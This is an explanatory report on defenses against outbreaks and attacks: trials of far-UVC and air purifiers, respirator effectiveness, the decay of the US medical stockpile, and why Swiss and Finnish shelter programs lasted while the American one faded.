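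Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) says the figure of 184 was achieved within safe exposure limits, but the peak dose was within only the American limit for skin and was 18 times the stricter international limit. The medium setting's peak was close to the international limit, so 35 is a better figure for planning, and it is still far more than the 20 air changes that US operating rooms require.

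The bacteria were harder to kill with far-UVC than influenza or common coronaviruses, so the lamps might work better against those viruses. However, Eadie and colleagues warn that the lamps could do much worse in larger rooms with poorly mixed air than in their chamber. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) tested four lamps against a mouse virus under more realistic conditions, in a room where people were cleaning cages. Neither experiment measured whether people caught fewer infections.

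### Trials in real buildings

Some older trials of conventional ultraviolet light were encouraging. Eadie and colleagues cite one in which researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. With lamps in the upper part of the ward, 9.5 percent of the animals became infected, compared with 35 percent without them.

Recent randomized trials in care homes have had disappointing results. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (2026), Hay, Brierley and colleagues put filters in the shared rooms and some bedrooms of English homes. *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* (2024) reports a smaller trial of bedroom filters in Australia. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues installed ultraviolet devices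 in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms. A school study by Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues, *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* (2025), compared real purifiers with identical-looking ones that had no filter.

| Trial | Setting | Result with the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | 91 care homes | 0.92 times as many respiratory infections (95% interval 0.64–1.33) |
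| *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* | 135 residents | 25% infected, compared with 34% without (not significant) |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | 4 care homes | 0.91 times as many respiratory infections (0.77–1.09) |
| Sun and colleagues | 200 classrooms | 0.50 times the odds of high virus levels in the air (0.08–3.25) |

None of these main results is statistically significant. Shoubridge and colleagues also found 12.2 percent fewer infections per week when they analyzed the trend over the whole trial, but they chose that analysis only after the pandemic forced them to extend the study. Sun and colleagues detected about one fewer type of virus per classroom.

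The equipment in the English trial may have been too weak. Bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting, which cleans 60 cubic meters of air an hour, or less than two air changes an hour in a 36-cubic-meter bedroom. Hay and colleagues doubt that residents would have accepted more noise and cold air.

Alternatively, most infections may have spread by touch or at close range, and cleaning the room's air does little to prevent either. Staff have to stand close to residents to wash or feed them. Hay and colleagues did not measure air quality, so their trial can't show which explanation is right.

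Other results are more favorable but are weaker evidence. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* describes two Swiss classes in which filters removed 77 percent of particles and absences for respiratory infections fell from 22 to 13. With only 38 students, the drop could be due to chance. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* (2026) mentions a randomized trial in 95 Italian classrooms, where purifiers reduced pollution by 28 percent and absences by 11 percent.

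The most dramatic result comes from Denmark. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, report 88 percent fewer hospital-treated infections in a care home with far-UVC lamps in its common rooms. A second home, which also had lamps in residents' rooms, had only 31 percent fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant, although more lamps should have worked at least as well. The trial compared these two homes with ten that had no far-UVC, so each arrangement of lamps was tested in only one home. The homes were not assigned at random, and the infections included urinary ones, which lamps in a dining room are unlikely to prevent. One of the researchers worked for the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call for a randomized trial.

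### Respirators

A reusable respirator has a rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters. It typically costs a few tens of dollars and lasts for years, so a hospital that owns one for each worker depends much less on the disposable masks that ran short in 2020. Many models release exhaled breath through an unfiltered valve, so they protect the wearer better than the people nearby.

In laboratory tests, an N95 disposable respirator must stop at least 95 percent of the particles that are hardest to filter, and the best reusable filters stop 99.97 percent. In practice, leaks around the face matter more than the filter. The US workplace regulator, OSHA, therefore gives both disposable respirators and reusable half-masks a protection factor of 10, meaning that someone whose mask fits well should breathe in no more than a tenth of the particles in the air. Reusable full-face masks get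 a factor of 50.

Those factors apply only while people are wearing the masks. If someone wears a respirator with protection factor *F* for a share *w* of their exposure, the share of the dose that remains is

(1 − *w*) + *w*/*F*.

| Protection factor | Worn for all exposure | Worn for 90% | Worn for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% of the dose | 19% | 55% |
| 50 | 2% of the dose | 12% | 51% |

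For someone who wears a mask half the time, the better model makes almost no difference.

Field trials fit this pattern. In *N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza Among Health Care Personnel*, Radonovich and colleagues (2019) asked US clinic staff to wear either an N95 respirator or a medical mask near patients with respiratory illness. Influenza infected 8.2 percent of the respirator group and 7.2 percent of the mask group per season, and the difference was not significant. Staff could still catch influenza from colleagues or at home. MacIntyre and colleagues (2013) compared different wearing times among 1,669 hospital workers in Beijing. Respiratory illness affected 17 percent of those who wore medical masks, 12 percent of those who wore an N95 only for risky tasks, and 7 percent of those who wore one for the whole shift. They measured symptoms rather than confirmed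 infection, so their result is weaker evidence than the American one.

Few people would wear a respirator at work every day as a precaution against an attack. Lerner and colleagues expect that many would not comply even if governments asked them to. Households and employers can buy respirators and test their fit in advance, but someone still has to notice the outbreak and tell people to put them on.

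### Buterin's factor of 18

In his argument for hardening the world, Buterin estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to the airways' immune defenses by 1.5. These factors multiply to 18, within his stated range of 10 to 20. He concludes that with all three measures, no existing airborne disease could spread, not even measles.

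Measles' reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects, is usually estimated at 12 to 18 where nobody is immune.

| Measures in place | Measles' reproduction number |
|---|---|
| None | 12–18 |
| Better air | 3–4.5 |
| Better air and stronger immunity | 2–3 |
| All three, including testing and quarantine | 0.7–1 |

An outbreak shrinks only when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so Buterin's figures leave no margin at the upper end of the range. Clean air alone doesn't stop measles. At the upper end, transmission has to fall by a further factor of 4.5, and testing and quarantine account for a factor of 3. A sensor might detect an infection automatically, but the infected person has to believe the result and stay at home, perhaps without pay. Part of the protection therefore still depends on real-time decisions by millions of people.

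A less contagious disease would be easier to stop. The original strain of COVID-19 had a reproduction number of about 3, which a fourfold reduction would bring down to 0.75. But for better air to achieve that reduction, the trials would have to show a ratio of 0.25, and the intervals in both Hay and colleagues' and Shoubridge and colleagues' results exclude a ratio that low for the equipment they tested. Buterin could reply that he has much stronger equipment in mind, in nearly every building.

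Stronger equipment would not be enough if too much transmission happened outside treated air. The respirator formula applies here too, with *w* as the share of transmission that passes through treated air and *F* as the factor by which the equipment reduces it. If that share is 90 percent, the equipment must cut transmission in treated air sixfold to cut overall transmission fourfold. If the share is 60 percent, even perfectly clean air would cut overall transmission only 2.5-fold.

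Air cleaning doesn't stop a pathogen that spreads by contact, in food or water, or through insects and other animals. It also doesn't protect people outdoors, where wind usually dilutes the pathogen but people can still infect each other at close range. A respirator works outdoors, but it can't protect against contaminated food or a mosquito bite. The fans and lamps that clean air stop working in a power cut, which an attacker could cause while releasing the pathogen.

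When a pathogen is very infectious, cutting the inhaled dose lowers the chance of infection by a smaller proportion. In a standard model first developed for measles, that chance is 1 − e^(−dose), with the dose measured in suitable units. Cutting a dose of 0.2 to a quarter reduces the chance nearly fourfold, from 18 to 5 percent, but cutting a dose of 4 to a quarter reduces it only from 98 to 63 percent. Someone who spends all day near a person shedding a lot of virus may therefore gain much less than the air measurements suggest.

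Even halving transmission would allow more time for a vaccine. If each infected person infects three others after five days, cases double about every three days. Halving transmission would lengthen that to about eight and a half days, although the outbreak would still grow because the reproduction number would stay above one.

### Costs and safety

Hay and colleagues estimate that a HEPA unit costs £240, plus £27 a year for electricity and £62 a year for a new filter. Fifteen units would cost a care home about £10,275 over five years, or roughly £60 per resident per year in a home with 35 residents. Equipping every care home in England would cost about £154 million.

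Far-UVC may clean more air than purifiers for the same money. In a discussion of *You Can Just Buy Far-UVC* in January 2026, a founder of the lamp company Aerolamp estimated that one lamp in a small room does as much against influenza or COVID-19 as 1,000 cubic feet of clean air a minute. A good purifier running quietly provides about 250. The founder still advised people to buy a purifier first, partly because it mixes the air. Damon Binder has also argued for putting filtration ahead of far-UVC, while Jeff Kaufman replies that far-UVC could clean much more air for the same cost and noise.

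Studies so far have found no lasting harm to skin or eyes from properly filtered far-UVC lamps, but nobody has followed large numbers of people exposed every day for decades. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, explain that the light can also produce ozone, which reacts with other chemicals indoors to form fine particles. In preliminary measurements, Kristensen and colleagues found ozone below their instrument's detection limit, though levels could be higher in poorly ventilated rooms. Ventilation and filters reduce this risk, so the lamps work best as an addition to them.

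### Standards and deployment

ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241 in 2023 to control infectious particles in buildings. It sets a target for clean air per person, which is 40 cubic feet a minute in a classroom. Outdoor air, filters and ultraviolet light can all help to meet the target.

A typical classroom in Sun and colleagues' trial held 20 people in about 250 cubic meters and would need 5.5 air changes per hour. Ventilation provided 3.3 and the four purifiers added 2.9, so the room met the target only with the purifiers running. Even with the target met, the trial found no clear drop in the odds of high virus levels, but it was too small to reliably detect a reduction of less than two-thirds.

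The standard's targets apply in an "infection risk management mode", which someone has to switch on when the risk of disease is high. Waiting for that decision loses the main advantage of clean air against an unknown pathogen. Owners can avoid the delay by running the equipment all the time, but this costs more and makes constant noise. The standard is also voluntary unless a government writes it into law or a building code.

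Far-UVC remains rare. Anyone can buy a lamp, but Works in Progress notes that no regulator vouches for the technology as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for large trials that would help their competitors just as much. *Lighting The Way* (Huang, 2025) lists missing safety and performance standards among the obstacles to using it in hospitals. For *Class-ACT*, Noakes, Burridge and colleagues (2025) planned to test ultraviolet devices in English primary schools but dropped that part of the trial because there was no adequate guidance on using them. The HEPA filters they did test cut particles by 48 percent.

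Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on pandemic defenses, is trying to fill the gap. In March 2025 it published a research plan that begins with measuring the necessary doses of far-UVC and ends with randomized trials. One of its grants funds tests of far-UVC on particles that people breathe out (UNMC, *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient*, 2025). By January 2026, Blueprint was inviting proposals for how to run a trial that measures infections (Nnadi, *Request for feedback on FIR EOI (Far-UVC protocol)*, 2026).

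Other trials are further along. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out a randomized trial of far-UVC in care homes in Nova Scotia. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial of 848 conventional ultraviolet devices in 12 nursing homes, which was due to end in April 2026. Hidden filters block the light in some devices, so staff can't tell which ones work. That should make the French trial's results more reliable than those of earlier care-home trials, in which staff knew when the equipment was on.

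These trials measure protection against ordinary infections, which is what a care-home manager would be paying for. Hay and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not justify buying filters for that purpose. If governments want clean air in place before a rare and much worse outbreak, they will probably have to pay for it themselves or require it in building codes.

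## Why did the US medical stockpile decay before COVID-19?

In 2006 the US government bought 104 million N95 respirators for the Strategic National Stockpile to prepare for a rare outbreak. It used most of them within four years and never fully replaced them. In December 2019, just before COVID-19 reached the country, the stockpile held 12.6 million.

The stockpile is a reserve of medicines and equipment that HHS keeps for emergencies. It began in 1999 with $51 million and was meant for responding to biological and chemical attacks. Congress broadened its purpose after the anthrax letters of 2001, and HHS has since used it in hurricanes and epidemics. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) lists vaccines, antibiotics, antidotes, protective equipment and ventilators among its contents. The Congressional Research Service puts their value before COVID-19 at about $8 billion.

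The health secretary decides what to buy, with advice from experts from several agencies. Until 2016 these experts reviewed the stock every year and recommended purchases three years ahead. In an emergency, a state's governor usually asks for supplies, HHS sends them free, and state officials pass them on to hospitals. For an attack with an unknown agent, HHS keeps 50-ton "push packages" of general supplies that can reach any part of the country within 12 hours of a decision to send them.

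### How the respirators ran out

HHS issued three-quarters of the stockpile's N95s during the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain*, a 2017 article by Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues that the stockpile's director co-wrote. That would be about 78 million masks. *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Press Democrat, gives 85 million and adds that the manufacturers' trade association urged the government in mid-2009 to restock immediately.

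Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that health workers would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion N95s in a severe influenza pandemic. The 12.6 million left in the stockpile in 2019 were less than 1 percent of the lower figure. The Project On Government Oversight's *Mask Confusion* puts the number of health workers and emergency responders in the country at up to 18 million, so the stockpile could not have given each of them one mask.

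It is unclear how many of the remaining respirators had not expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *Much-needed supplies for responding to COVID-19 remain limited* counts 12 million unexpired respirators in February 2020. But officials told GAO that they had acquired most of the stockpile's protective equipment in response to the 2009 pandemic, and most respirators have a shelf life of five years. The Project On Government Oversight describes millions of expired N95s in the stockpile and elsewhere and conflicting federal advice about whether to use them.

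Some of the ventilators didn't work either. The New York Times reported in April 2020 that about 2,100 were unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer. That may explain most of the difference between GAO's count of 19,000 for December 2019 and the Federation of American Scientists' count of 16,600 for early March 2020.

The delivery system held up much better than the stock. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023) found that staff shipped about 90 percent of the relevant supplies between March 11 and March 24, 2020. But they followed an influenza plan that divided supplies by population, so the places with the worst outbreaks got too little. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022), New Jersey received less than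 5 percent of the N95s it requested that month, while North Dakota requested none and received over 73,000.

In the Senate report, staff of the Democratic majority harshly criticize the Trump administration's delays. The government placed no large orders for protective equipment until March 21, although one American manufacturer had been offering to increase production since January. The government then ordered 598 million N95s from five companies. Less than 2 percent of them arrived in May, about as many as the stockpile had held to begin with. Ordering in January would have helped, but hospitals would still have needed respirators while the factories caught up.

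### Why HHS bought other things

Between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to stockpile purchases, not counting COVID-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of this went to preparations for anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1 percent of the total, went to protective equipment.

The government put anthrax vaccine ahead of masks because hardly anybody else buys the vaccine, and the manufacturer may stop making it if the government stops ordering. Four anthrax and smallpox products from a single company cost $1.7 billion, and the 2016 review had recommended buying them partly to keep production going. Masks have plenty of other buyers, and a former director of the stockpile testified that the expert group had advised against spending scarce money on such commercially available products.

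This reasoning works for an anthrax attack on one city, because suppliers elsewhere can send what they have, but it fails in a pandemic, when everybody wants the same product at once. The 2009 pandemic had already caused a two-to-three-year backlog of orders for respirators and masks. In August 2019, a federal exercise called Crimson Contagion predicted that manufacturers could not meet demand and that countries would keep supplies for their own citizens. HHS circulated the findings in January 2020, too late to act on them.

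A government worried about a deliberate attack had reason to prepare for anthrax and smallpox, since both are plausible weapons. But an attacker can choose a different pathogen, and a respirator would still work against it if it spread through the air, so 0.1 percent was far too little.

The inspector general also blames an administrative lapse. The expert group did not meet from 2018 to 2020 because HHS was reorganizing it, and nobody completed the annual reviews for 2017 through 2019. The lapse probably made little difference to the supply of masks, because the 2016 review had concentrated on attacks and influenza drugs, and later reviews would presumably have recommended much the same.

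Money was a bigger constraint. Two advisory bodies warned HHS in 2013 that the stockpile was accumulating "unfunded requirements", and participants in a 2016 National Academies workshop thought its role was already broad and might need better focus. Much of the shortfall arose before the budget reached Congress, since GAO found that in most years Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the administration had requested. Until 2018 the stockpile belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and officials told the inspector general that they could not request more for it without cutting the agency's other programs.

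### The replacement formula

A stock of *N* items with a shelf life of *L* years needs

*N* ÷ *L* replacements a year.

Maintaining a stock of 500 million respirators that last five years means replacing 100 million a year. Assuming each costs 75 cents, that comes to $75 million a year, plus storage. The $75 million is about an eighth of the stockpile's budget before the pandemic, which The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) puts at roughly $600 million a year.

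The effect of not paying this bill depends on whether the government bought, say, 100 million respirators in each of the past five years or all 500 million this year.

| Years without any purchase | Usable, if bought over five years | Usable, if bought all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 million | 500 million |
| 1 | 400 million | 500 million |
| 2 | 300 million | 500 million |
| 3 | 200 million | 500 million |
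| 4 | 100 million | 500 million |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Each skipped year saves $75 million immediately and does no harm unless a pandemic comes. Catching up gets harder as the gap grows. After three skipped years, the government would have to buy 400 million respirators in the fourth to restore the full stock. That would cost $300 million, half the stockpile's budget.

Buying everything at once is riskier still, because the stock looks healthy until it all expires together. Governments tend to buy this way because emergencies produce large one-off grants. Congress paid for the 2006 respirators with supplemental influenza funding, and passed more supplemental funding after the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Patel and colleagues recommend buying a fifth of the target every year, which makes the cost predictable and gives manufacturers steady orders.

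Hospitals had the same problem. Five years after the 2009 pandemic, they found that replacing their own respirators could cost many millions of dollars, according to HICprevent's *As 2009 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals face 'sticker shock'*.

### California's mobile hospitals

California built its own reserve in 2006, under Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger. It included three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each, which cost $18.3 million. The other supplies included 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 more beds, according to CalMatters. UCSF (2012) values the state's whole stock at $139.2 million.

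In 2011, during a budget crisis, Governor Jerry Brown and the California legislature cut the $1.7 million a year that kept the hospitals ready. A legislator warned in the Los Angeles Times (*Save California's 'hospitals in a box'*, 2011) that without maintenance the hospitals would be useless in a disaster, because crews would first have to test the equipment and replace old medicines. By 2013 the state had no plan to maintain them, the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013) reported. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, officials gave parts of the reserve to local agencies and the National Guard, the respirators expired, and the state did not rebuild the stock when its revenue recovered.

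Critics often contrast the tiny saving of $1.7 million with what California lacked in 2020. This is fair for the hospitals, which cost about 9 percent of their purchase price per year to maintain. But $1.7 million would not have kept the respirators in date, because replacing a fifth of the 50 million every year, at 75 cents each, would have cost $7.5 million a year.

### Which defenses decay in the same way

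The formula applies to other advance defenses that wear out. Care homes have to replace the filters in their air cleaners, and a power company has to retrain crews who forget how to run substations by hand. A float switch or a one-way data link lasts much longer. A proof about software doesn't age, but it stops applying when somebody changes the program. When a government has a choice, it is worth paying extra for a defense that lasts longer, because it will survive more years of low funding.

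Some of the problems were specific to masks. Masks are cheap, ordinary products, so it was easy to assume that hospitals could buy them when needed. It would be hard to assume this about a large transformer that takes over two years to arrive. Demand for masks also rose worldwide at the same time, and the Senate report says that foreign factories made at least 80 percent of America's surgical masks, gowns and gloves.

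### Making a stock last

The Food and Drug Administration tests samples of some stockpiled drugs and extends their expiry dates if they are still good. Lyon and colleagues reported in 2006 that 88 percent of the batches tested under a federal program could be kept at least a year longer, with an average extension of five and a half years. Extending the life of 500 million respirators from five years to ten would halve the replacements to 50 million a year. But stockpiled products still expire eventually, and health workers may not trust an old mask, especially if agencies disagree about it.

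Rotation means giving stock to hospitals for everyday use before it expires and buying fresh stock in its place. The largest stock that rotation can keep fresh is annual use multiplied by shelf life. If hospitals normally used 50 million respirators a year, they could keep 250 million fresh, half of the stock in the example. Smallpox vaccine has too little everyday use for this to work. Officials told GAO that the stockpile also had no legal authority to sell its products, and that paying a supplier to store and rotate cheap items such as masks generally costs more than just storing them. With rotation, hospitals may receive a respirator model that their staff have never been fitted for.

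Contracts for reserve production allow a smaller stockpile, because the stock only has to last until factories increase output. After COVID-19 began, HHS set a target of 300 million N95s to cover 90 days. If manufacturers could meet the full demand after 30 days, 100 million would be enough. To promise this, manufacturers need idle machines, raw materials and trained workers, which someone has to pay for every year. In May 2020, the manufacturer that had offered to increase production turned down a one-year federal contract because it was too short to be sustainable. Reserve factories would also need power and working networks, which an attacker might disrupt.

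Reusable respirators may be the best remedy for this shortage. Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables* describes hospitals adopting them when their disposable ones expired. If the government bought one for each of 18 million health workers and responders at $30 apiece, it would spend $540 million. If each lasted ten years, replacements would cost $54 million a year, plus spare filters. The 500 million disposable respirators would cost $75 million a year to replace and would run out in 28 days if every worker used one a day. Hospitals would still have to fit, clean and store the reusable ones.

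### Rebuilding since 2020

HHS spent $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief money on supplies for the stockpile in the 2020 and 2021 financial years. GAO gives these quantities:

| Item | December 2019 | February 2022 | 90-day target |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 626 million | 300 million |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 412 million | 400 million |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.3 billion | 4.5 billion |
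| Gowns or coveralls | 4.8 million | 79 million | 265 million |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 158,000 | 168,000 |

This was a large improvement, but it was another one-off purchase. Respirators from 2020 and 2021 with a five-year shelf life expire in 2025 and 2026. HHS kept some from expiring unused by offering up to 400 million to the public in early 2022. Keeping a stock of 626 million respirators in date would mean replacing about 125 million a year. HHS also expected to pay $111 million a year to store, maintain and deliver the ventilators, or about $700 per ventilator.

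Regular funding has grown more slowly than these costs. Congress provided $845 million for the stockpile in 2022 and $980 million in 2024. HHS had estimated that it needed $1.8 billion in 2022 to maintain its stock and add newly developed products. Federal agencies requested a large increase in July 2026, which suggests that they still consider their funding inadequate.

GAO's 2022 report found that the stockpile held most of the recommended types of product but often too few of each, and that HHS had not estimated the cost of closing the gaps. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) also found problems in coordination with states and tribes. As of April 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General still listed all six recommendations from its 2023 report as open, including one to rely less on foreign suppliers.

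HHS has since worked to strengthen the drug supply. *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026), by ASPR, the HHS agency that runs the stockpile, reports that a new reserve of drug ingredients received its first deliveries at the end of 2025. ASPR is also helping 14 companies make more than 30 important medicines in the United States. In November, ASPR (2026) described adding resilience measures to its manufacturing contracts and advised companies to spread production over several sites, so that one flood or power cut would not stop all production.

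The government now wants states to stockpile more masks and other ordinary supplies. ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program*, which followed an executive order of March 2025, helps them build stocks of products they can buy commercially. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the national stockpile gives priority to specialized products, many of which are hard to buy elsewhere. A similar policy left the national stockpile short of masks in 2020, but states are now supposed to fill the gap. Local stocks can reach hospitals faster, and North Dakota has turned a small cache in a garage into a statewide reserve. But California cut its stocks in 2011, and because most states must balance their budgets every year, a recession could lead many of them to do the same at once.

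## Why did some countries keep their shelters and others not?

Switzerland has kept its bomb shelters through 60 years of changing budgets, largely because the state does not pay for most of them. In areas without enough shelter places, anyone putting up a large residential building has to include a shelter, and other builders pay a fee. Finland also requires shelters in new buildings. The United States funded its shelter program through yearly appropriations, as it did its medical stockpile, and the program faded within two decades.

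| | Switzerland | Finland | United States, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Over 9 million | 4.8 million | 195 million found, 103 million stocked |
| Population | About 9 million | About 5.5 million | About 203 million |
| Who paid for the space | Mostly owners of new buildings | Owners of new buildings | Nobody, since the rooms already existed |
| Time allowed to make it ready | 5 days | 72 hours | None needed if stocked |

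### A duty to build

The Swiss duty dates from a federal law of October 1963. *Shelters for the population*, a guide from the federal civil protection office (BABS), reports about 370,000 shelters. Most are in the basements of houses and blocks of flats, with reinforced concrete walls, a blast door and a filter against poison gas and fallout. Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* reports shelter coverage of 107 percent of residents in the canton of Bern and 76 percent in Geneva.

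To set the fee that some builders can pay instead of building a shelter, the Swiss civil protection office had independent engineers calculate how much more a shelter costs than an ordinary cellar of the same size. VBS's *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the Swiss defense ministry's report on its new shelter rules, gives an average of 1,400 francs (about €1,500) per place. The old fee of 400 to 800 francs had fallen well below this, so paying it saved builders money. Since January 2026 the fee has been 1,400 francs.

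A building with 38 rooms needs 25 places, which add 35,000 francs to its cost. If the building costs five million francs, that is 0.7 percent, and few buyers would notice it in the price of a flat. The homeowners' association did notice the added cost and asked for a fee of 465 to 930 francs.

Finland made shelters mandatory under apartment blocks and office buildings in the 1950s, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023). About 5,500 shelters are in Helsinki. They have room for 900,000 people, more than the city's permanent population, according to the City of Helsinki's *Civil defence*.

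Swiss and Finnish owners can use their shelters in peacetime. A Swiss shelter may serve as a wine cellar, archive or playroom if the owner does not alter the concrete, doors or ventilation and can clear it within five days. Some owners exceed these limits, and one shelter builder found a pottery kiln in a shelter. In Finland, a Christmas theme park near Rovaniemi doubles as a shelter. Everyday use makes the duty to have a shelter easier to accept, because most owners want a cellar anyway. But because the shelters are in use, someone has to order them cleared days before an attack.

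### Upkeep and the Sonnenberg exercise

A shelter's concrete lasts 80 to 100 years, but its ventilation, filters and rubber seals last about 40. Swiss authorities must inspect every shelter at least once a decade, but inspectors can't tell by looking whether a sealed gas filter still works. The new rules therefore go by age. Once an inspection finds that these parts have reached 40 years, the owner must replace them within five years. Since inspections can be ten years apart, some parts will be 55 before anyone replaces them.

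The Swiss defence ministry (VBS) concedes that the Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) has no reliable figures on the age and condition of the country's shelters. The smallest, in single homes, are a particular problem. Swissinfo puts their number at about 100,000 and says many have ventilation units that are no longer made. The federal government and the cantons would like to phase out these small shelters, though BABS says there are no plans to abolish them altogether.

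Finland has better evidence, from 245 inspection records examined by the Finnish Ministry of the Interior (2023). It found that 91 percent of the shelters met its criteria for conventional weapons and 83 percent met those for gas and radiation. If those records are representative and the failing shelters are of average size, about 800,000 places would not keep out gas or fallout properly. Some faults, such as a broken sewer valve, would take longer to repair than the 72 hours the law allows. The ministry blames neglect and ignorance. The person in charge is often an outside property manager who looks after several buildings and could not prepare all their shelters at once. But the equipment is sturdy, and most neglected shelters need only modest repairs. The ministry recommended better training, clearer guidance, changes to the law and a review of where the shelters are.

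The best-known failure is Sonnenberg, a pair of motorway tunnels in Lucerne that opened in 1976 and was meant to shelter 20,000 people, a third of the city. Tunnels and Tunnelling puts the cost at $32.5 million, or about $1,600 per place, part of which the motorway helped to pay for. In 1987 the city tried to set up 10,000 bunks in one of the tunnels within a week. SwissCommunity's *Sonnenberg bunker is drawing attention due to the war in Ukraine* reports that the trolleys carrying the bunks got stuck in the corridors and that one of the four concrete doors would not close properly. According to Swissinfo, the city never fixed these faults because of the cost. In 2002 it cut the shelter to 2,000 places, which it can now fill within 24 hours.

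Sonnenberg had about 0.2 percent of the country's shelter places, and much less can go wrong in a cellar with one door and a few bunks. But the exercise showed a risk of shared use, because the tunnel's planners relied on a conversion so complicated that nobody knew whether it would work until 11 years after the tunnel opened. Inspecting the door and the trolleys separately might not have revealed whether the whole conversion would work.

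### The American survey

In May 1961, President Kennedy proposed to identify shelter space in existing buildings and provide more in new ones to protect people from fallout, the radioactive dust that falls after a nuclear explosion. Military engineers looked for rooms where people would receive no more than a fortieth of the radiation outdoors. If the owner agreed, the government put up a sign and supplied food, water containers, medical kits and radiation meters.

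GAO's *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971) reports that the survey had found 195 million shelter places by June 1970. The survey was quick and cheap, but the Office of Civil Defense had no authority to build or subsidize shelters, so it could use only rooms that other people had built for other reasons. Big buildings stand mostly in city centers, so major cities had 2.5 places per resident, while the rest of the country had fewer than 0.4.

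The U.S. Congress passed up several chances to subsidize shelters. In 1963 the House passed a bill to help pay for them, but a Senate committee postponed it until the country had decided about missile defense. The federal civil defense office later asked for a few million dollars to test paying builders about $10 per shelter space, and Congress gave it nothing. From fiscal year 1963 to 1970, presidents requested $2.05 billion for civil defense and Congress appropriated $771 million, or 38 percent. The requests also shrank, from $757 million for 1963 to $77 million for 1970, partly because the executive branch had come to expect cuts.

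Households did not make up the shortfall in shelters. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* reports that the market for home fallout shelters boomed in 1961 and had collapsed by 1963, and that an estimated 600 shelter companies went bankrupt.

In the 1970s the food in the public shelters spoiled, and federal planners turned to "crisis relocation", which meant moving city dwellers to the countryside over several days if war seemed likely. This required no construction, but it replaced existing shelters with a plan that depended on a president making a huge decision early and correctly. The Reagan administration proposed a $4.2 billion program based on it in 1982. Congress funded little of the program, many local governments refused to take part, and the idea was abandoned within a few years.

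### Would the American shelters have worked?

In Time's *The Sheltered Life*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara says that merely marking existing shelter sites with signs could save at least 10 to 15 million lives. Later government studies, which GAO summarizes, estimated the deaths from a hypothetical attack in 1975 on a population of 226 million. Without shelters, 104 million people would die, about half of them from fallout.

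| Program | People with shelter | Lives saved | Total cost | Cost per additional life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters found by January 1969 | 40% | 26 million | $639 million | $25 |
| Continue the survey to 1975 | 54% | 30 million | $995 million | $89 |
| Add ventilation kits for basements | 68% | 41 million | $1,059 million | $6 |
| Add subsidies for new buildings | 86% | 49 million | $2,166 million | $138 |
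| Add specially built shelters | 100% | 55 million | $4,686 million | $420 |

The last column divides each step's extra cost by the extra lives it saves. By these figures, ventilation kits, which let more people breathe in the same basement, cost very little for each extra life saved, but the office couldn't get money for them either.

The estimates are probably too high. They assume the United States had a missile defense, but it never built one that covered the country. They also don't account for later deaths from hunger or disease among people who survived the explosions and fallout.

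Fallout shelters could have saved many people who were far from the targets of a nuclear attack, but too few of the shelters were in those areas. In a hypothetical attack that GAO cites, only 46 percent of those who survived the explosions would also survive the fallout without shelter, compared with 97 percent in shelters that met the standard and 90 percent in rooms that blocked much less radiation. Critics said that shelters were useless against thermonuclear weapons, and *Nuclear Fallout Shelters Were Never Going to Work* mocks the idea of 50 million Americans surviving "by scurrying to the nearest basement". This criticism is fair for people near a target, because the program did nothing about blast or heat, and most of its shelter spaces were in the cities an enemy was likely to hit.

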